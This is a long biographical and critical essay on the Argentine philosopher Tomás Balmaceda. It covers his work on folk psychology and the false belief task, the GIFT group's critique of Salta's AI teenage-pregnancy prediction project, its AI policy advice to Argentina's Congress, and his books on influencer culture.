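# Tomás Balmaceda: career and work of an Argentine philosopher of mind and technology journalist

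## Training, university posts and work in philosophy of mind

Tomás Balmaceda is an Argentine philosopher and journalist. He holds a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Buenos Aires (UBA), and his early research in philosophy of mind examined how people come to attribute thoughts and feelings to one another. He later co-founded GIFT, a research group on artificial intelligence, philosophy and technology. He has also worked for the press and written books for general readers.

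### Degree and posts

Balmaceda's doctorate is poorly documented. In 2018 the Sociedad Argentina de Análisis Filosófico (SADAF), a learned society for analytic philosophy in Buenos Aires, published a volume he co-edited. Its notes on contributors, *Sobre los autores*, describe him as a doctor of philosophy from UBA but do not give the thesis's title, date or supervisor, which remain unconfirmed. His 2014 book covers the same field and runs to 376 pages, so it is an obvious candidate for the published thesis, but this is a guess. Patricia Brunsteins (2017) went through the book chapter by chapter in *Tomás Balmaceda, Psicología de Sentido Común* and mentioned no thesis.

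According to SADAF, in 2018 he taught Fundamentos de Filosofía (foundations of philosophy) in UBA XXI, the university's distance-learning programme, and was associate professor of Philosophy of Mind at UCES, a private university in Buenos Aires. He was also a member of SADAF and took part in two research projects, one on psychological attribution under the philosopher Diana Pérez and one on definitions of art under Ricardo Ibarlucía. *Tomás Balmaceda*, an undated speaker page from the South American Business Forum, lists him as teaching at UBA and the Universidad de San Andrés. The page is probably later, since the 2018 notes don't include San Andrés or GIFT. Two other posts, dated to 2023, lack a confirmed source: head of practical classes (*jefe de trabajos prácticos*) at UBA, and researcher at the philosophy institute that SADAF shares with the state.

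Balmaceda's affiliations combine the names of three organisations, CONICET, the Instituto de Investigaciones Filosóficas (IIF) and SADAF. CONICET, Argentina's national council for scientific and technical research, employs career researchers, pays fellows and supports institutes, including the IIF, which it runs jointly with SADAF. SADAF is also a society with its own members, publishing house and journal, *Análisis Filosófico*. A philosopher can therefore work with colleagues at the IIF without drawing a CONICET salary. In the *Introducción* and acknowledgements to their 2018 volume, Balmaceda and Karina Pedace thanked a project group that met at the institute. Some of the group's members taught at universities and listed no CONICET post.

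Balmaceda's documented tie to CONICET is a postdoctoral fellowship, which is a temporary grant. He thanked the council for it in *Three decades of False Belief Task* (2016) and named Pérez as his director. In 2018 SADAF listed CONICET career ranks for Pérez (principal researcher) and Diego Lawler (independent researcher, a grade on the council's scale), but none for Balmaceda. An affiliation ending in "CONICET" is not evidence that he is one of its career researchers, and whether he ever became one is unconfirmed.

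### The debate over folk psychology

Someone who sees a neighbour at her front door, patting her pockets, easily concludes that she wants to get in and thinks she has lost her keys. Philosophers call this everyday ability to explain and predict behaviour by mental states folk psychology, or *psicología de sentido común* in Spanish. Psychological attribution means ascribing the states themselves, here a desire and a belief. The puzzle is how people do this when they can't directly observe another person's mental states.

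Theory theorists answer that people have a tacit theory of mind, a body of generalisations about how perceptions, beliefs and desires lead to action. The onlooker applies these generalisations to the neighbour much as a mechanic applies what she knows about engines. Theory theorists disagree about where the theory comes from. Some think it is innate, some think each child works it out, and others think children absorb it from their culture.

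In 1986 the philosophers Jane Heal and Robert Gordon independently proposed simulation theory, which holds that an onlooker needs no theory of her neighbour's mind because she can use her own as a model. In one common version, she feeds pretend beliefs and desires into her own decision-making, runs it "offline" so that no action follows, and ascribes the result to the other person. The psychologist Paul Harris compared this to judging grammar. An English speaker can predict very well which sentences other English speakers will find ungrammatical, without being able to state the rules, because she relies on her own sense of what sounds right and assumes that theirs is similar.

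From the 1990s a loose group of philosophers began to reject the picture that both camps shared. Those who favour embodied approaches hold that the body helps to constitute mental life, and that much of what others feel is visible in their faces, postures and gestures. Enactive theorists emphasise interaction. They hold that two people who adjust to each other moment by moment make sense of the situation together, and neither needs to infer a hidden state first. Defenders of the second-person perspective, a label borrowed from grammar, argue that theory theorists treat the other person as a "she" under observation and simulation theorists start from "I", while most of life consists of dealing with a "you" who responds. In *The second-person perspective on mental attribution*, Antoni Gomila (2002) limited the idea to spontaneous, reciprocal attributions made face to face, and argued that they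 come first in a child's development.

### The false belief task

Balmaceda's 2016 article is about the experiment psychologists settled on to show who has the ability and who lacks it. It began with a 1978 study in which the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff showed an adult chimpanzee called Sarah videos of a person trying to reach distant food or get out of a locked cage. They then offered her photographs that included the solution, such as a stick or a key. Sarah chose well, and Premack and Woodruff concluded that she had understood what the person was trying to do.

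Three philosophers who commented on the study, Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman, noticed the same flaw in it. As long as a person's beliefs are true, an observer can predict what that person will do from the state of the world alone, without thinking about anyone's mind. A good test therefore has to involve a false belief, because only then does what the person believes differ from the facts.

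Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner created the first false-belief test in 1983, using a story about a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate while he is out. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the test two years later.

1. A child watches two puppets, Sally and Anne, who have a ball, a basket and a box. Sally puts the ball in the basket and leaves.
2. While Sally is away, Anne takes the ball out of the basket and hides it in the box.
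3. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her ball. The right answer to this "belief question" is the basket, because Sally did not see the move.
4. The experimenter then asks where the ball really is (the box) and where it was at the beginning (the basket). These check that the child has followed and remembered the story.

A child who answers "the box" at step 3 has relied on her own knowledge of where the ball is, while a child who answers everything correctly has distinguished the facts from what Sally believes. In Wimmer and Perner's group of 36 Austrian children, most of those aged four and five failed and most of those aged six to nine passed. In later versions of the task, children passed from about age four. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith tested 20 autistic children, 14 with Down syndrome and 27 with neither condition. Four in five of the autistic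 children failed, while most of the children with Down syndrome passed despite having a lower mental age. The experimenters inferred that autistic children have a specific difficulty with ascribing beliefs, separate from general intelligence.

Balmaceda reconstructed the reasoning behind all such tests in three premises. First, a subject passes if she can infer what someone with a false belief will do. Second, if she makes that inference by using the concept of false belief, she has mastered the concept of belief. Third, if she has mastered that concept, she has the skills of folk psychology. The conclusion is that anyone who passes has those skills.

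The argument as worded is not quite valid. The first premise is that anyone with the ability passes, but the conclusion follows only if nobody passes without the ability. The reconstruction is still useful because the objections in the rest of the article can be sorted by the premise they weaken.

The strongest challenge to the first premise comes from Paul Bloom and Tim German, who argued in 2000 that passing the test takes more than an understanding of belief. The child also has to follow a narrative, remember two locations, notice what Sally could not see and interpret the experimenter's question correctly, so a child who has the concept of belief could still fail. The most striking evidence comes from a 1995 study of deaf children by Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal. Deaf children of deaf parents, who grow up with sign language, passed at about four, like hearing children. Among deaf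 children of hearing parents, who met sign language only at school, 83 per cent failed, even though they were between eight and thirteen. Either conversation about beliefs helps to build folk psychology, or the task is partly a language test. Balmaceda thought the evidence too weak to support the first reading and used the results mainly to question the test.

Bloom and German's other objection concerns the third premise. They argue that folk psychology involves far more than predicting where Sally will look for her ball. By about age two, years before they pass this false-belief task, children join in pretend play and attribute goals to others.

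A 2005 experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon challenged the second premise. Instead of asking a spoken question, they measured where infants looked. They showed 56 infants of 15 months an actor who hid a toy in one of two boxes. The infants looked longer when the actor later searched in a place that did not match what she should have believed. Balmaceda concludes that either infants of that age have the concept of belief or success never required it. He also notes that the direction of a gaze is much harder to interpret than an answer.

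His conclusions are more sceptical than the article's abstract suggests. He doubted that experiments could settle disputes in this field, since theory theorists and simulation theorists had both explained the same results. Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington said three-year-olds fail the tests because their theory of mind is immature, while Harris said they cannot yet simulate someone whose position differs much from their own. Balmaceda added that theoretical ideas shape even the experiments that seem least theoretical.

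The second point is well supported, but the first goes too far, even on the evidence he presents. Gopnik and Henry Wellman made a real argument from a variant task in which a packet of Smarties sweets turns out to hold pencils. After seeing the pencils, young children often misreport what they themselves had thought was inside a moment earlier. If simulation depends on direct access to one's own mind, that mistake counts against some simulation theories, though it does not refute all of them. Both camps also had to reconsider an assumption they had taken for granted after the infant studies, so the evidence does seem to have made a difference.

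### The "Cartesian approach" and the missing body

The main idea of Balmaceda's earlier book, *Psicología de Sentido Común. Pasado, presente y futuros* (2014), is that the older rival theories of folk psychology belong together. He grouped theory theory and simulation theory with the modular theories of Leslie and Baron-Cohen, for whom the ability depends on specialised mechanisms that mature in the child's brain, and called them all "the Cartesian approach". Its proponents believe that the purpose of folk psychology is to explain and predict behaviour, that mental states are internal and hidden and must be reached by some processing mechanism, and that the false belief task provides evidence of the ability.

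He contrasted this family with "the new approaches": Shaun Gallagher's interaction theory, Daniel Hutto's view that children learn to understand reasons through stories, and the second-person perspective. Brunsteins reported that he still agreed with theory theorists that people sometimes use generalisations about others, though he found their notion of a theory unclear. He also suspected that simulation needs some theory to organise it. His final position is pluralist, holding that dealings between people are too varied for any one strategy to explain, so several mechanisms may coexist. He thought a good account should be embodied and give emotions a place beside beliefs and desires.

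Brunsteins, a philosopher at the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba, called the book stimulating and its style relaxed and untraditional. She noted Balmaceda's marked preference for empirical material, from the false belief task to mirror neurons. She ended her review with reservations, framed as questions. She wanted criteria for telling the models apart and an account of whether the models within the Cartesian family could coexist. Above all, she asked how such different phenomena fit together under one broad notion of folk psychology. That is a fair question, because pluralism is plausible here but remains incomplete as a theory until someone specifies which mechanism works when. The field is small, and Balmaceda (2011), in *Patricia Brunsteins, La psicología folk. Teorías, prácticas y perspectivas*, had already reviewed her own book on the subject in the same journal.

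Balmaceda returned to the body in *Corporalidad y atribución psicológica*, a chapter in *Temas de filosofía de la mente: Atribución psicológica*, the volume he edited with Pedace in 2018. He asked how analytic philosophers had come to leave the body out. He began with Descartes and tried to be fair to him. Descartes denied that the soul sits in the body like a pilot in a ship, a point the familiar caricature of a ghost in a machine omits, and he never discussed how we attribute mental states to others. But Balmaceda drew two consequences from Descartes's dualism. Interpreting other people becomes a purely mental activity, and their bodies become a source of clues to mental states that lie elsewhere.

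Later philosophers gave up the immaterial soul but still neglected the body. Balmaceda blamed this on the computational picture of the mind, on which thinking is the manipulation of internal representations according to rules. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system does, the procedure it follows and the physical material that carries it out, and he held that each level can be studied fairly independently. The body belongs to the lowest level, where in principle any suitable hardware would do. The philosopher Susan Hurley compared the resulting picture to a sandwich, with perception and action as the bread and cognition as the filling. Balmaceda preferred to call this neglect a "forgetting" (*olvido*) of the body, because he was not sure that anyone had hidden it on purpose.

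Balmaceda relied on Gallagher and on the Argentine philosopher Carolina Scotto, an early defender of the second-person perspective, to restore the body's role in how we understand others. Gallagher claims that in most encounters we grasp intentions directly in what people do. Theorising and simulating are real skills, but we need them only occasionally. Scotto described attributing mental states as a practical skill that people exercise in public, reciprocally and usually without reflection. On this view, we can see that someone is happy or upset without decoding a symptom, because the expression is part of the emotion.

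Balmaceda also relayed the philosopher Andy Clark's warning that "embodied" covers two different claims. The first is that the body is a working part of a larger mechanism that includes brain and world, and that its contribution could in principle be computed. The second is that a human kind of mind depends on having a human kind of body. Balmaceda did not say which claim Gallagher and Scotto need. This weakens the chapter because the first claim is compatible with much of the computational view he wanted to abandon.

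The reviews were favourable. Scotto (2019), in *Tomás Balmaceda y Karina Pedace (eds.), Temas de filosofía de la mente*, praised the chapter for clarifying the frameworks behind many current debates. She was not a detached reader, since the chapter relies on her 2002 article and her review appeared in the journal of the society that published the book. Juan Manuel González de Piñera (2019), in *Tomás Balmaceda y Karina Pedace (compiladores), Temas de filosofía de la mente*, published in the Mexican journal *Diánoia*, highlighted the argument that theory and simulation are a false dichotomy because both rest on the same unexamined assumptions. He also credited Balmaceda with admitting that the newer positions do not form a harmonious set.

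Neither reviewer raised the obvious difficulty posed by the Sally test. Joy shows in a face, but Sally's belief that a ball is in a basket doesn't show, at least until she walks over to look for it, and the test was to predict where she would walk. In the same 2018 volume, Pérez and Gomila conceded, as Scotto noted, that more complex mental phenomena may also need the first- and third-person perspectives. Miguel Ángel Sebastián's *El papel de las interacciones en la teoría de la mente* (2023) later questioned both how Pérez and Gomila define second-person interactions and how much such interactions can explain.

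## Research and policy statements on artificial intelligence

Balmaceda took up artificial intelligence with colleagues from his earlier field. Pedace had edited the 2018 volume on psychological attribution with him, and Pérez and Lawler had contributed to it. The four are the members of GIFT (Grupo de Inteligencia Artificial, Filosofía y Tecnología), according to its host institute, IIF-SADAF-CONICET. They study the ethical, political, epistemological and metaphysical problems of AI from an analytic perspective. SABF names Balmaceda as the founder, but a 2023 biographical note lists Pedace as co-founder. The two coordinate the group, according to IIF-SADAF-CONICET's *Karina Pedace*.

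GIFT's founding year is unconfirmed. The earliest dated work from the collaboration is the *Caja de Herramientas Humanísticas para IA* (humanistic toolbox for AI), which the four published in 2020 with M. Zeller Echenique. GIFT took part in a Latin American consultation on the first draft of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, so the group must have existed by November 2021, when UNESCO adopted the recommendation. *Inteligencia artificial y regulación en Argentina* (2024), a text that Pedace, Balmaceda and colleagues prepared for Congress, mentions the consultation.

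*Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* (Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda, 2023) cites the toolbox for two claims. One is that no technology is neutral, since its designers always choose among many options and none is objectively correct. The other is that an algorithm's output can never exceed its input, so flawed data lead to flawed conclusions. What else the toolbox proposes is unconfirmed.

Balmaceda's reasons for turning to AI are also unconfirmed. Garbulsky (2021), in *#110 Tomás Balmaceda, el sindicalista de la filosofía*, introduced him to podcast listeners as a philosopher interested in the mind, technology and AI. His GIFT colleague Pérez (2024) connects these subjects in *La IA entre nosotros*, though this is her account, not his. She begins with Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if a person exchanging written messages with it takes it for a human. By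 that criterion, a machine's intelligence depends on whether people attribute thoughts to it.

Pérez then borrows Dennett's distinction between the "intentional stance", in which people predict a thing's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, and the "design stance", in which they ask what it was built to do. She thinks chatbots draw users into the intentional stance, and that nobody can hold both stances at once, just as nobody can see the duck and the rabbit in the ambiguous drawing at the same time. She recommends the design stance for evaluating and regulating systems built to do a specific task. Balmaceda and his co-authors took much the same approach to an Argentine case, asking who had built a system, for what purpose and with what data.

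### The Salta pregnancy predictions

Balmaceda discusses the case in his article with Pedace and Tobías Schleider, a lawyer with a doctorate in the philosophy of law. They submitted it to the journal *Revista CTS* in June 2021, and it came out in July 2023. The journal's author notes list the two posts Balmaceda held that year, as head of practical classes at UBA and researcher at the IIF.

In 2017 Juan Manuel Urtubey, then governor of the north-western province of Salta, announced an agreement with Microsoft's Argentine subsidiary to apply AI to the province's "most urgent problems". Teenage pregnancy was one of the main ones. Mothers under 19 had 4,914 children in Salta that year, more than 18 per cent of all births. A third partner was the CONIN Foundation, whose president, the physician Abel Albino, campaigned against legal abortion and the use of condoms.

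The data came from a survey that the provincial government and civil society organisations carried out during 2016 and 2017 in poor neighbourhoods of the city of Salta, the province's capital. Of the almost 300,000 people they covered, 12,692 were girls and adolescents between 10 and 19 years old. Surveyors asked about personal details such as age, ethnicity and country of origin, and about living conditions such as hot water and the number of people in the home. They also asked whether the girl was or had been pregnant. They obtained consent from the "head of household" if she was a minor.

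The project's developers used these answers to train a boosted decision tree. A single decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they have hot water at home. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The province's Ministry of Early Childhood received the resulting list of girls, with an estimated probability of pregnancy for each.

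Urtubey promoted the project by saying that the technology could predict teenage pregnancies five or six years ahead, identifying by name and address the girl who was "86 per cent predestined" to have one. Pablo Abeleira, the ministry's technology coordinator, said the model had been almost 90 per cent accurate in a pilot test in the city.

Those two percentages may not measure the same thing. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 girls will become pregnant and 900 will not, and a model classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly. It flags 90 of the 100, but also 90 of the 900. Although the model is 90 per cent accurate, a girl it flags has only a 50 per cent chance of becoming pregnant.

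There were also reasons to doubt the accuracy figure. In 2018 researchers at UBA's applied AI laboratory (LIAA) examined a published case study of the system and found that its developers had evaluated the model on data that were not distinct from the training data, which can inflate accuracy. Suppose a model has memorised its training records and classifies 70 per cent of new girls correctly. In a test with 50 girls from the training data and 50 new ones, it would get all of the first group and 35 of the second right, scoring 85 per cent. Only a test with entirely new girls would give the true figure of 70 per cent. Boosted trees can be prone to this problem because each added tree may fit quirks of the training records that do not recur in new data. Pedace and colleagues gave no corrected figure for the Salta model, so the size of the inflation is unknown.

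The laboratory also objected that the survey recorded past and current pregnancies, while the government wanted to predict future ones. A model trained on such answers identifies girls who resemble those already pregnant, and some of the resemblance may result from pregnancy, since a baby adds a person to the household. A proper five-year forecast would require recording the girls' circumstances and returning five years later. Urtubey was making his claim by April 2018, less than three years after the survey began, so nobody could have checked it yet.

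People often conceal teenage pregnancies, and the LIAA researchers warned that rules derived from incomplete answers would be wrong even if the developers had built and tested the model properly.

### The officials' defence

Two researchers for the World Wide Web Foundation, Juan Ortiz Freuler and Carlos Iglesias, asked the ministry to reply to these criticisms, and it did. Officials said the laboratory had examined an old version of the model and that the current one used independent databases for evaluation. They considered the data appropriate because they regularly updated and retrained the model, which was probabilistic in any case. They also denied that the sample was biased, saying that the ministry's job was to help vulnerable populations and that it wanted predictions only about them.

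Pedace and colleagues dismissed the reply as ad hoc a little too quickly. Independent test data would answer the laboratory's first objection, but the public could not check the claim because the province had not released the databases or the model's design. Restricting the predictions to poor neighbourhoods also reasonably answers the complaint that the sample did not represent the whole province, but it does not address concealed pregnancies. Retraining doesn't help much either if the new data still describe pregnancies that have already happened.

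In promotional statements, Microsoft called the project innovative and unique in the country. It said that people had provided their information voluntarily and that the algorithms would alert the government to characteristics that could lead to pregnancy or school dropout. "Voluntarily" overstates a girl's own consent where the head of the household had consented on her behalf. Pedace and colleagues recorded no reply from Microsoft to the critics.

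The officials said least about what would happen to a girl on the list. In an interview, Abeleira mentioned "family strengthening" and a "human approach". When the interviewer asked whether the programme included sex education and condoms, he said his team passed the results to the relevant departments. Pedace and colleagues concluded that the project had no visible plan for prevention and put girls at high risk of stigma, an objection that would hold even if the predictions were excellent.

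### The argument against value neutrality

The Salta case illustrates a more general claim, that value-neutral AI is impossible in principle. According to Pedace and colleagues, some defenders of the opposing view hope that AI could put into practice John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society.

They argue against this by first distinguishing two senses of the word "algorithm". In the narrow sense, an algorithm is a mathematical construct, such as a neural network, that people choose because it has solved similar problems before. In the extended sense, it is a technological system assembled for a purpose from training data, a learning algorithm in the narrow sense and the resulting statistical model. People who cite the mathematics to show that AI is neutral are using the narrow sense, but the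 system that affected girls in Salta was an algorithm in the extended sense.

Pedace and colleagues also draw on a philosophical tradition that rejects a sharp division between facts and values. They take up Hilary Putnam's point that description and evaluation are intertwined in ordinary language, and Helen Longino's criticism that a partial, male-centred view of science has passed for a universal one. They do not defend these positions at length, so their argument rests mostly on the human choices they identify in the building of a system.

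The process starts when someone decides what the problem is. In Salta, the officials treated teenage pregnancy as a fact about girls and left out the men involved. Asking which adults were abusing children, or which neighbourhoods lacked contraception, would have produced a different system.

People then choose the data, and they can go wrong in two ways. A model of lung problems after COVID-19 that used records only from private clinics in Buenos Aires would probably fail for patients in public hospitals, because the sample is unrepresentative. A lending model might use accurate records and still favour men, because women more often have informal jobs or do care work that nobody counts as employment. Better sampling would help with the first problem but not the second.

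Developers also choose a type of model. Every learning algorithm has to favour some generalisations over others to go beyond the examples it has. Linear regression, for instance, fits straight-line relationships and misses curved ones. Pedace and colleagues conclude from David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem that no machine-learning algorithm is best for every task.

The last choice is how many mistakes to tolerate, since any statistical model will make some. If the Salta ministry had listed every girl with an estimated probability of pregnancy above 30 per cent, it would have missed fewer future pregnancies than with a threshold of 70 per cent, but it would also have listed more girls wrongly. Which threshold is better depends on whether the list leads to useful help or to stigma, and data cannot settle how to weigh one against the other. Philosophers of science call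 this the argument from inductive risk, and it is probably the best reason to accept the article's main claim.

The choice of model is much weaker evidence. A preference for straight lines is a "bias" in the technical sense, but it isn't a prejudice, and the theorem has no moral content. The article uses the same word for both meanings, which makes it easy to slide from "people's values shape every algorithm" to the conclusion that algorithms "inexorably" lead to biased decisions. The designer of a smoke alarm also has to weigh false alarms against missed fires, so the alarm reflects value judgments, but nobody would call it unfair for that reason alone.

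Some systems can still be less biased than others. If a face-recognition system fails on dark skin, developers can retrain it with more representative photographs. Their choices will still reflect values, but the system will be better than it was. Pedace and colleagues seem to accept this, since they recommend comparing several models and updating old data.

In a footnote they add that their objections do not necessarily commit them to relativism, the view that standards are better or worse only from a particular standpoint, but the article needs more explanation of this point. They write that no stage of development has an objectively correct choice, but they also call it an unbreakable golden rule that developers must not test a model on its training data. These statements cannot both be true as they stand. They could reasonably resolve the conflict by saying that some methods are simply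 wrong for a given purpose, while people can still dispute the purpose itself on the basis of their values. They could then condemn the Salta test as bad science and the Salta project as bad policy, for separate reasons.

Pedace and colleagues make modest recommendations. They call for qualified and active human supervision at every stage, constant critical review of results, and a public debate among developers, companies, researchers, civil society and the state. They believe data science works best when it combines human experience with algorithms. These suggestions are sensible, but the Salta project already had human supervisors, and they were the ones making the exaggerated claims. Ortiz Freuler and Iglesias had identified a more specific problem, which was that nobody could independently audit the project without access to the databases and the model's design. Pedace and colleagues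 report this finding but do not demand such access themselves.

### The Transnational Institute essay

Balmaceda, Pedace and Schleider (2023) told the story again, more angrily, in *What Artificial Intelligence is hiding*, written for the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy organisation based in Amsterdam. They framed it with *The Wizard of Oz*, a book that Urtubey's government had given to schoolchildren. The dog Toto pulls back a curtain and exposes an ordinary man working the wizard's levers, and they wanted readers to look for the people behind AI in the same way.

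In the journal they had concentrated on bias and method. Here they wrote that states and large corporations could use AI as an instrument of "control, surveillance and domination". They accused the partners in Salta of promoting, with Microsoft's complicity, a conservative idea of the family in which women's bodies exist for reproduction. Albino's public campaigns make this a plausible reading of CONIN's aims, but they are weak evidence of Microsoft's motives, which may have been purely commercial.

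The essay is stronger on rights. Balmaceda and colleagues argued that the project violated the girls' autonomy and privacy by cataloguing them without their consent and apparently without their knowledge. They pointed out that all pregnancies in young girls, and many in older teenagers, result from rape, so a system that assigns risk to the girl hides the man responsible. They also rejected the assumption that pregnancy must end a girl's schooling, since some inclusive programmes have helped reduce dropout.

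The authors described the survey differently in the journal and in the essay. In the journal, they described a survey of adolescents, with consent from heads of household. In the essay, they wrote that the interviews were with the heads of household, especially fathers, and that nobody invited the girls to take part. This matters because a father may not know about his daughter's pregnancy or may not admit to it. They also called the promised prediction technically impossible, which is too strong, because a risk can in principle be estimated with suitable data collected over several years. The province lacked evidence that it had done so.

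The essay is also misleading about how the project ended. Balmaceda and his colleagues wrote that Urtubey "was not re-elected" in 2019 and that the new administration then terminated the programme. In fact, Urtubey could not seek re-election as governor because he was finishing his third consecutive term, the most that the provincial constitution then allowed. He ran unsuccessfully for vice-president of Argentina instead. In the journal, Balmaceda and his colleagues were more cautious and wrote only that the grand claims seemed to have gone quiet since the change of government.

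### Advice to Congress and recent work

On 6 August 2024 Ignacio Mastroleo, a bioethicist and co-author of GIFT's text on national AI policy, read it to the science and technology committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. The group used a football expression, *parar la pelota* (stop the ball), to ask legislators to pause and think before writing a general AI law. It wanted a committee of experts from every relevant field and from across the country to compare foreign rules and use earlier work, including the strategic plans of the two previous Argentine governments and Colombia's AI road map.

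Pedace and colleagues did not want everything to wait for this committee, and for medical tools they pointed to the guidance on AI for health that the World Health Organization had been publishing since 2021. Hospital ethics committees and medicines regulators were already assessing AI tools for prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and they needed answers that a general law would not provide. Treating these cases separately is sensible, because regulators can't postpone their assessments until Congress defines artificial intelligence.

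Their argument for including philosophers returns to a theme of the Salta article. An algorithm can solve a practical problem, and philosophers can help ask whether it is the right problem. Engineers might use AI to get a driver from A to B faster, but the better question might be how to improve mobility and the quality of transport throughout the city of Buenos Aires. The answers to these two questions could conflict. The authors added that legislators and scientists can also take this perspective without a degree in philosophy.

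The text is about how to deliberate and contains hardly any rules. Pérez was more specific in her article of the same year. She suggested that where harm is clearly foreseeable, developers should have to prove a product is safe before they sell it, as pharmaceutical companies do with new drugs. She also favoured compulsory watermarks on AI-generated images, citing a young Argentine man who had used AI to produce fake nude pictures of women. Balmaceda did not co-sign that article, so these proposals are not evidence of his position. Argentina had no general AI law when the committee met, and it is unconfirmed whether Congress has passed one since.

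GIFT also organises workshops on AI and philosophy. IIF-SADAF-CONICET announced the third, on democracy, rights and society, for November 2024. The call for papers for the fourth, Grupo GIFT's *Inteligencia artificial y filosofía* (2025), scheduled it for 13 and 14 November 2025, at SADAF and online. The organisers invited up to 20 papers on the opportunities and limits of AI in health, education, scientific research, public policy and the arts, with Steven Gouveia of the University of Porto as guest. Balmaceda may have supervised a doctoral thesis on technical reason at UBA in 2025, but this lacks a confirmed source.

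## Journalism and books for general readers

Balmaceda was writing for the public long before he published anything on AI. According to *Cultura de la influencia* (Balmaceda, De Paoli and Marenco, 2022), he started online with a blog almost two decades before the book came out, and it led to unusual professional opportunities. Juan Marenco also had a blog in those years, which is how they met. The journalist Miriam De Paoli later asked Balmaceda to help her design a communication workshop for young people. The three have written at least two books together.

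### Press and broadcast work

His press career is even harder to date than his doctorate. The Uruguayan station Radiomundo introduced him in April 2025 as a philosopher and journalist who had worked for *La Nación*, *Infobae* and *Página/12*, according to the programme description in ivy.fm's *Podcasts about Balmaceda*. The station gave no dates, job titles or subjects. His bylines at the three publications are unconfirmed, so he may have been a staff reporter, a columnist or an occasional contributor. Some of the interviews in *Cultura de la influencia* began as articles for newspapers, magazines and websites, but the three authors did not say which ones.

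His guest appearances are easier to date. He talked to Garbulsky for an hour and a half in November 2021. In August 2023 he spent an hour discussing the dilemmas of AI and its effects on culture and everyday life on the first episode of *F5*, a podcast by the digital citizenship group Faro Digital. This is his earliest confirmed interview about AI. In November 2023 he joined the podcast *Modo Historia* to discuss the computer game *Indiana Jones and the Fate of Atlantis*. Radiomundo praised him for connecting classical thought with pop culture, and the description seems accurate. It is not confirmed whether he has had a regular programme of his own, or what he said in a 2025 talk at the National University of Cuyo, in Mendoza, on whether AI produces genuine knowledge.

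Two early articles in *Infotechnology*, a magazine from the business daily El Cronista, cover subjects that Balmaceda works on. Neither quotes him, and no confirmed byline shows that he wrote them. They show how far the Argentine press had explored these subjects before GIFT published its toolbox in 2020.

The first, from December 2017, is about philosophers who work on technology. Diego Lawler, later a member of GIFT, told the magazine that people design technology according to plans that contain ideas of the good life and of the dangers people want to banish. This is close to the case Balmaceda and his colleagues later made against value neutrality. The magazine's main example was the trolley problem, in which a bystander can save five people from a runaway tram by diverting it towards one. Philosophers had discussed it for decades as a theoretical exercise, and now the programmers of driverless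 cars might have to settle something like it. The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi had just visited Buenos Aires, where he spoke at SADAF and at the software company Globant.

The second article, published in El Cronista in May 2018, is about algorithms in public policy. Besides the Salta project, it mentions a formula for allocating places in Buenos Aires schools and Prometea, a program that predicts how simple legal cases will be resolved. Valeria Milanes, a lawyer at the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles, said officials should first ask whether a decision needs automating. She complained of a "festive" adoption of technology by people who expected it to solve deep-rooted social problems by magic. Luciana Ferrer, a computer scientist who had helped write UBA's criticism of the Salta model, said that such an algorithm had to be public. She attributed the bias to the data from which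 a machine learns. Balmaceda and his co-authors later looked for bias at every stage of the work.

### *Cultura de la influencia* and *Generación invisible*

Marea published *Cultura de la influencia. La fuerza suave que está moldeando una nueva sociedad* ("the soft force that is shaping a new society"), by Balmaceda, De Paoli and Marenco, in October 2022. Its main claim is that a style of persuasion developed on social networks has spread to marketing, politics, journalism and how people think about their own identities. They call influence a "force without force" because an influencer wins people over by seeming close and trustworthy, without needing to pressure them. They attribute this to four pairs of qualities: content and curation, creativity and constancy, community and trust, and coherence and consistency.

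They begin with Gutenberg, who announced his printing press in 1440. A sizeable part of the population did not come into contact with a printed book until the nineteenth century. Smartphone makers, by contrast, took six years after the first iPhone of 2007 to produce a billion devices. The authors conclude that no recent technology has affected so many people so deeply, and that society has no time to think the change through as it did with print.

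The contrast is real, but they exaggerate it. They count from the invention of print but from the first big commercial success of phones, although they mention that BellSouth and IBM had announced a smartphone in 1993. Counting from 1993 gives twenty years, which is still very fast. They also write that nine billion people were expected to have a mobile device by 2025, which is more than the world's population. Perhaps someone counted devices or subscriptions as people. They do admit that treating the connected phone as universal is a "stylistic hyperbole", since some people cannot afford one and others choose not to have one.

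Marenco had a commercial interest in the subject as chief executive of Be Influencers, which the authors describe as Argentina's first digital marketing agency focused on influencers. They disclose his role in the prologue, and at the end Marenco thanks his staff and says that much of them is in the book. Readers of the publicity might not have known about this interest, since America Reads Spanish's *Marea Editorial presents the edition of Cultura de la influencia* calls him a journalist and promises a "rigorous analysis".

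The tie matters most in the chapter on marketing. As the authors say in the prologue, the book doesn't offer tips on becoming an influencer, but this chapter is a guide to hiring one. It explains to companies how to choose candidates, read their followers' comments, spot fraud, agree on a price and measure results. Marenco's agency did this work for its clients. His experience probably improved the advice, but it also gave him a reason to believe the book's closing prediction that influencers are here to stay. The authors quote Paulina Cocina, herself an influencer, in support of that prediction.

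SABF lists *Generación invisible: Ni jóvenes ni viejos, cómo y cuándo perdimos el liderazgo* among Balmaceda's latest books, but its date, publisher and any co-authors are unconfirmed. The subtitle means "neither young nor old, how and when we lost the leadership", so the book is presumably about the declining standing of people in middle age. By 2022 De Paoli was working on longevity, a closely related field, but this does not establish that she was an author of the book or had a commercial stake in it.

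### The argument of *Los últimos humanos*

In the glossary of their 2022 book, Balmaceda, De Paoli and Marenco defined a feed as a stream of content that a user scrolls through, in similar blocks that follow one another. They did not mention who or what orders the blocks, which was central to their argument four years later. They present *Los últimos humanos* (Galerna, 2026) as a bet on resisting "the end of the common world".

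Balmaceda explained the thesis on 26 July 2026 in an interview with the news site Política Argentina. He said that social networks arrived with the promise of a public square where anyone could speak and be heard. Then TikTok introduced its "For You" tab, and users began to see posts that a recommendation algorithm predicted they would like, instead of posts from the people they followed.

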